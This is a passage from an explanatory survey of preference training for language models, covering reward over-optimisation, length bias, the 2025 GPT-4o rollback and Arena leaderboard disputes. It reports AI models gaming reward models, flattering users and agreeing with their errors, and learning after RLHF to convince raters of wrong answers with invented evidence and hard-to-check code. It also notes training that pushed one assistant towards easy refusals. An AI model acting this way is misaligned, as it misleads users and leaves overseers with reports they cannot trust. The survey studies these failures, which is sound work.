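3. They optimised the answers for the proxy's score, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO.
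4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the number of samples grew, best-of-N sampling picked these answers:

| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
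| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but it was lost again at a hundred. The last row also shows that the gold model is an imperfect judge, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The average gold scores, measured from the starting model's, were close to

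$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the initial gain, and $\beta$ (not the KL penalty of the same name) controls how quickly the gain erodes. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N sampling (the values are invented). With ten samples, the divergence is 1.40, so $d$ is 1.18 and the gold score is $1.18 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 1.18)$, or 0.90. The gold score rises to 1.18 with 100 samples and 1.25 with 1,000. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. By 60,000 samples, it has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy score has kept rising.

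The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The predictions matched the results, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve afterwards would be.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to produce the same improvement or the same decline. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore little help in setting a limit for the other.

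Two kinds of error in the proxy help to explain the curves. One is random noise added to the gold score. If the noise has the same spread as the gold score, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score only 1 point above average. Such noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy scores indicate, but it cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the other kind, errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

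The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so bad labels cannot explain the decline. In real training, raters may also fail to choose what they actually want, and this design cannot measure that problem.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. In the invented example, with a worse reward model ($\beta = 0.3$), the gold score would peak at 0.83 with about 43 samples, instead of at 1.25 with 1,400.

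More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a benefit, but training four times on the same ones did not. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

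Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If developers allow too little divergence, they waste some of what the data could teach, and if they allow too much, they risk over-optimisation. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

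They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. On this curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak score slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000, but takes ten times as much new data.

The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. A formula in which gains rise in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly, at 57%. The researchers picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model, using neither human preferences nor a trained policy, so the formula has not been tested in a real training run.

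### The same decline without a gold model

Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's assistant for over-optimisation by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They tuned the assistant to score highly with one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores matched early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The check could miss faults shared by both halves of the data, but crowdworkers' ratings of successive versions of the assistant also didn't match the reward model's predictions.

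A single training run can push a model too far towards harmlessness and not far enough towards helpfulness. During training, the assistant's harmlessness scores reached the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range. The researchers think this is because refusing is easy to learn. A model only has to recognise a harmful request and say it cannot answer, whereas helping takes skill.

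DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL control and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose KL control, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

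The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was more robust and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, which suggests that this decline has something in common with the one seen in reinforcement learning.

Their causes may still differ, because DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody has compared, as in likelihood displacement. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. A policy that gives each of these two answers half the time fits the data well, but so does one that always gives the third.

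Developers cannot easily find the peak from DPO's own training statistics. Among models of the same size, win rates had almost no relation to how accurately the policy's implied scores ranked preference pairs. To find the peak, someone has to judge newly generated answers during training.

### Remedies for over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the gold score is near its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

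Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3, because of a single high score. Ranking answers by their lowest score instead favours the second answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this rule and another that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, using a gold model as the judge. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Both rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling, even with 12,500 samples, and improved performance by up to about 75% over a single reward model. A plain average of the five scores did not prevent it when the labels contained errors. With PPO, both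 rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

However, the reversed labels were random, and an ensemble of models can cancel out random errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but separate pre-training costs far more, and even these models shared some errors.

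Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the tuned model's answers and train a new reward model on them, as Anthropic did every week. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in a simulation and found a similar pattern. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains from each round shrank. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

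Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before judging a response. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that greater reasoning ability does not always make these models harder to exploit.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied feature that preference training can exaggerate. Raters tend to choose longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied how much of RLHF's benefit came from length alone, using reward models trained on three public sets of helpfulness preferences. These models scored longer answers much higher, and much of the rise in scores during reinforcement learning came from answers getting longer.

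They then removed the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone. This reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model, as measured by simulated preferences. The result casts doubt on the reward models, but its cause is unclear. The judge may have shared their bias towards length, or the starting model's answers may really have been too short. The result does not apply to every task, since length explained only part of the gain in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation trial.

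The length bias begins in the labels, and training can amplify it. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, length explained more of the implied scores in the smallest model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length because it cannot learn subtler ones. If so, a more capable model would reduce the bias even without new labels. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation in their tests and may have made it worse.

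Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked at what happens to other faults when developers suppress length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward model's score. At the strongest setting, each token cost 0.08 points, so an answer 34 tokens shorter saved about 2.7 points. They ran each setting four times:

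| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the model had probably not lost its knowledge. The same preference training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

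Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty does not stop training from rewarding other features that the reward model overrates. Words that express doubt take up space, so leaving them out shortens an answer and makes it sound surer, which plausibly explains the higher confidence. Accuracy may have fallen for another reason, such as less room to work towards an answer, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

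Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss such failures. The researchers re-examined a published correction that adjusts reward scores for length after training. It cut the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But developers choose among answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four leading reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction. In three of the four, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

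The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another fault, even if the test uses the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on which answers the tuned model writes. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another fault taking its place. Twelve did show that the tuned model's answers improved, but did not report whether other faults had grown. The practical lesson is to test corrections on answers from the tuned model and to measure confidence and flattery as well as length.

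### Agreement with the user

Suppose a user asks who was president in 2006 and adds, "I think he beat Al Gore in 2004." A sycophantic answer, one that tells the user what they want to hear, names George W. Bush but doesn't correct the mistake.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five leading assistants. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, gave up correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and repeated users' mistakes. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes this behaviour as consistent across the five assistants and several kinds of writing task. All five had gone through preference training, but this alone does not show that the training caused the behaviour, because base models also continue a text in keeping with how it began.

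Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had a language model describe how the two answers in each comparison differed in features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features. The analysis measured associations in real choices, so this result may partly reflect some other quality that was correlated with agreement but not included in the analysis.

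The next test compared purpose-written responses to common misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher almost half the time. People also sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer, though they usually preferred a helpful correction.

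Optimising answers for this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers prompted the reward model to favour truthful answers, choosing answers by its scores produced less sycophancy. Part of the problem therefore comes from the criteria developers give a reward model, which they can change without collecting new labels.

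Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that earlier work often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction was responsible for sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises their proposed mechanism: if the starting model's agreeing answers already tend to score higher, preference training strengthens the link between agreement and high scores.

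The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. After training, the odds of an agreeing answer are

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}.$$

Suppose that the starting model goes along with the user's mistake about Al Gore 30% of the time, and that agreement adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. The tuned model agrees 41% of the time with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 1$) and 98% of the time with a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$). The weak penalty turns a modest bias in the labels into near-constant agreement, even though the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly.

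The labels thus determine the direction of the change, and its size depends on the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that prevents agreement from increasing during preference training but otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. The correction would not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and claims that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers always mixes agreement with quality. The argument is convincing for more data of the same kind, but less so if raters have the time and sources to check each claim, since they could then reject the agreeing answer whenever it is wrong.

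Researchers still disagree about how much preference training adds to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) discusses a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. The paper argues that the findings conflict partly because of how researchers measure sycophancy.

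A common test for sycophancy counts how often a model changes its answer after the user makes a false claim. The count depends on both how strongly the claim influences the model and how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 62%, another gives it 88%, and a user's claim lowers the log-odds by 1 in both. The first model's probability falls to 38% and it changes its answer, while the second's falls to 73% and it keeps its answer. Only the first model would count as sycophantic on this test, even though the claim influenced both equally.

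According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, post-training changes how firm a model's answers are far more than how much a user's claim influences them. A change in the usual test score is therefore weak evidence that preference training has made a model more or less deferential. The same doubt applies to Lamparth and colleagues' finding that a length penalty had no significant effect on how often their model changed its answers under pressure.

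Correcting other faults, such as long-windedness, could still affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for differences between models and prompts, they found that answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Disagreeing politely takes more words, so penalising long answers could also make a model more likely to agree.

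### Wrong answers that raters approve

A sycophantic answer repeats what the user already believes. Training for approval could also teach a model to make its own mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Both kinds of task have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

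People judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, with only a few minutes for each. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programming problems.

A rise of this size can look like progress. Suppose that, both before and after training, half of a model's answers are wrong and raters approve 80% of the right ones. If their approval of wrong answers rises by 24 points, from 40% to 64%, the overall approval rate rises from 60% to 72%, although the model is no more accurate. The share of approved answers that are right falls from 67% to 56%.

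The trained model's answers contained clues to how this happened. On the reading questions, it sometimes supported a wrong answer with invented or selectively chosen evidence and a consistent argument. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests people tried while failing others. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, but training had rewarded answers that seemed right, even when they were wrong.

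This problem comes mostly from the labels, because raters cannot penalise an error they do not see. A larger reward model would copy their approval more accurately, and new comparisons under the same time limit would repeat the mistake. Giving raters more time, access to sources and automatic checks would address the cause more directly. For programming, developers can replace much of the raters' judgement with hidden tests, which is the idea behind training with verifiable rewards.

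The experiment used short time limits and tasks that are hard to check quickly, so its figures do not apply to a recipe or a birthday poem. They do suggest a risk with long documents and large programs, which even careful readers can check only in part. In Lamparth and colleagues' length experiment, the model's stated confidence after the penalty was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right, so users had less help deciding which answers to check.

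### Less variety, better generalisation

A model's answers can also become less varied without any single answer getting worse. A person who asks for one joke about coffee may not notice, but someone who asks for twenty may get nearly the same joke each time.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared models after instruction tuning and after RLHF on summarisation and instruction-following tasks. They sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning. RLHF greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. It also made answers to different prompts somewhat more alike, which suggests that the model had acquired a general style.

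The same RLHF models also generalised better to unfamiliar requests than models trained with instruction tuning alone. The summarisers were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, while the instruction-following models were tested on kinds of instructions that differed from those in training. The advantage of RLHF tended to grow as the test data became less like the training data. Better generalisation and reduced variety occurred together in these experiments, but this does not prove that a model must lose variety to generalise.

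When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both performance and the variety of answers to each prompt fell. In theory, a stronger penalty should protect variety and, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the groups whose preferences are rare in the data. But the theory describes the best possible policy, and real training may fall well short of it.

The labels may contribute as well. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters favour text that feels familiar, even when the alternative is equally good. If the preference for typical text adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to an answer's score, the best policy for a set of equally good answers becomes

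$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Raters then choose the most common joke over the rarest in only 61% of comparisons. But with $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 6, so tuning amplifies the raters' weak preference, as it does with sycophancy, and the tuned model tells the most common joke 95% of the time.

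The paper's remedy is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. This encourages the model to give a range instead of the most typical joke every time. In creative writing, this kind of prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues' request for four answers with diverse values had a similar effect. Preference training evidently leaves much of the variety in the model but makes it rarer in ordinary use.

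The loss of variety can also affect later training. Bai and colleagues worried that a model with narrower outputs would give raters less to choose between in the next round of comparisons, so they collected answers from several versions of the assistant at once, taken from different points in training. Less variety may do little harm on a mathematics problem with one right answer, provided the model has settled on a method that works. It matters more for stories, advice and contested questions, where many people may receive the same answer when several others would have served them equally well.

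## What deployed models and developers' reports show

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Most experiments on sycophancy had taken place in laboratories, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about the training.

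### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since May 2024. For each update, its developers test many small changes separately and then combine them. They first instruction-tune the model on answers from people or existing models, then train it with reinforcement learning. The reward combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

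The April update changed the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift larger.

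A small change in the mixture can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. At 40% of the weight, the agreeing answer scores higher by 0.06. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply the odds of a correction by 3.3 in the first case and by 0.55 in the second, although neither signal has changed.

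Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the comparisons that paid raters make. Users often have a stake in the reply and see no other reply to compare it with, and only some of them leave a rating. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. He believed the GPT-4o update was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. This is unclear from OpenAI's two accounts, because the company described thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping its models in the first and described the signal as an addition in the second.

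The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

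### Why the tests approved it

Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

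The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by users' approval. The early trials with paid raters had the same weakness. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely and made the launch look safer.

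OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It might let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.
- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

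The last of these addresses the first account's diagnosis, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is also the hardest to carry out, because a user's satisfaction a month later depends on hundreds of answers and much else, while a click arrives within seconds and applies to one answer.

The case shows that a model can win users' approval in a trial even though its developer considers it unfit for release. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account reports a version trained without that signal. OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment. It had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the update made an existing tendency worse. The case does not count against every kind of preference training either, since the primary signal that restrained sycophancy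 may itself have rested on people's judgements, though OpenAI does not say what that signal consisted of.

### Sycophancy in other deployed models

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy broadly, to include tailoring answers to exploit quirks in the people who judge them. Users may not notice sycophancy in this broad sense, and a study of deployed models suggests that they often don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who dealt with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

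This is direct evidence that the answer people choose can differ from the answer that is better for them. The participants' ratings would have been valid preference data by any usual standard, and training on them would have favoured the model that left people less willing to reconcile. The study compared sycophantic with less sycophantic answers, so it does not show which stage of training made the 11 models so agreeable.

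OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward, according to the model's August 2025 system card. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers from GPT-5 were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy during reinforcement learning when they measure it.

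### Arena's public votes

Arena, long known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena, collects preferences on a scale that no hired group of raters could match. Anyone can enter a prompt on its website, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with each language model as an item. On Arena's scale, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of

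$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of its decided contests, and one 10 points ahead 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena launched in 2023, when multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used chatbots, and its ranking soon influenced the press, investors and developers. Its votes also serve as training data. Developers who run their own models for the site see every prompt those models receive, and others can ask for 20% of the data on their models, including the votes. Developers therefore have both a reason to train for a high Arena score, which measures approval, and the data to do so.

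### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much that kind of training can achieve. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Simon Willison noted that Llama 4 Maverick had entered Arena's ranking in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", not to the model Meta had released.

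In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised version's contests, added the released model to the ranking and tightened their rules. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental.

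AI News reported that the released Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". Part of that version's appeal came from its layout and length. It fell from second place to fifth when Arena's "style control" corrected the scores for these features, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

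The two Mavericks come closer to a controlled comparison than most product releases, because they belong to the same family and differed greatly in popularity. But Meta has not explained how it made the experimental version, so the gap may come from instruction data, preference training or both. The experimental version dropped to fifth place when Arena corrected for style, so the style features Arena corrects for don't explain most of its lead over the released version.

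### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers can also raise an Arena score without training for it, by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the ranking for image tasks. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they disclose that they had entered some of its models in the ranking.

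This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and it inflates scores for the same reason. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a typical error of 10 points, which is roughly consistent with Arena's published margins of about 20 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. That corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equal opponent, a small advantage that can still move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

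Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, and the margins of error support this. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points, so the difference between them had a margin of about 30, well above the 17 points observed. The 38-point gap between the different versions just exceeded its margin of about 34, so voters probably did prefer one of those versions to the other.

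The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain in its simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that fresh votes after the release remove this gain.

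Fresh votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because voters prefer that version. In the second case, Arena and its critics disagree about what the ranking is for. Arena holds that a large gain must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is good. Its critics answer that the winning version may suit only Arena's voters and their questions. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address the incentive to test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores.

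To test how far a model can adapt to Arena, Singh and colleagues tuned models on instruction data with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not apply directly to human votes. The experiment also used instruction tuning rather than preference training, so familiarity with the questions was enough to produce the gain.

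One of their disputes is mostly about what counts as an open model. The researchers say fully open models received 8.9% of the data, while Arena says open models received 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The researchers count those separately, at 29.7%, which brings their combined share to 38.6%.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and to state openly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena will treat the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. The researchers had asked Arena to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three, and to publish every score. Unlike the provisional label, these measures would have discouraged developers from searching for the version that best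 suits the voters.

### Preference training in current recipes

Developers' technical reports from 2026 still describe training for qualities that no program can check, but the classic form of RLHF, which uses a reward model fitted to human comparisons, has become less common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has stopped using it. For tasks that are hard to verify, the company's developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and use a generative reward model, which reasons about an answer in words before scoring it.

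In DeepSeek-V4, the model being trained also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. DeepSeek says that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and claims that the scores are highly robust, but it gives no comparison with a conventional reward model. The obvious danger is that if the model scores its own habits too highly, training could reinforce them.

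*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model of the same name. Instruction tuning came first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (long jobs such as fixing software or searching the web), and then a general stage for "human-style alignment". The general stage aims first for correctness, because a polished answer with a factual error can mislead. It then aims for empathy, a natural style, and quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play.

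The GLM-5 developers combine three kinds of reward in the general stage because each has a different fault. Rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output only a score are efficient and steady, but the policy can learn to exploit superficial patterns in what they reward. Generative reward models are less prone to this, but their scores vary more between readings. The developers also show the policy answers written by human experts because they noticed that training on models' answers alone leads to verbose and formulaic prose.

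Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, divides the work in a similar way. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), rules score the model's answers on tasks with verifiable solutions, and generative reward models score the rest against the company's "internal value criteria". These include helpfulness, relevance, the right amount of detail and the look of anything the model designs. The developers use several rubrics for different settings, so that the model cannot succeed by exploiting just one.

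Human comparisons have not disappeared. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a reward model trained on human preference data for questions without a reference answer. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits, but gives no amounts. The recipes compare as follows:

| Model | Human input | AI feedback | Written criteria | Verifiable rewards | Distillation |
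|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A small set of annotations | The model judges its own answers | Rubrics | Rules and tests | From more than ten specialist models |
| *GLM-5* | Expert-written answers as guides to style | Generative reward models | Goals for correctness, empathy and task quality | Rules, tests and judged outcomes | From its own earlier stages |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Annotation for the instruction data | Generative reward models | Several rubrics | Rules | Imitation of answers from in-house expert models |
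| Qwen3 | Preference data for a reward model | A model compares answers with a reference | Not disclosed | Rules | From large models to small ones |
| GPT-4o, by OpenAI's account | Written answers and users' clicks | Not disclosed | Model Spec | Correctness is rewarded, method not disclosed | Existing models write some examples |
| Claude 4 | Human feedback, amount not disclosed | Constitutional AI | Constitution and character traits | Not described in detail | Not disclosed |

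The Chinese developers release their models' weights and describe their methods at length, while the American companies behind the most widely used chatbots disclose much less. The table is therefore a better guide to which methods exist than to how common each is. Even with a full description, measuring how much a training stage contributes requires scores from before and after it. The Qwen3 report gives these for its 32-billion-parameter model, but the last stage of reinforcement learning mixed rewards based on human preferences with other kinds, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the preferences.

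### Merging specialists

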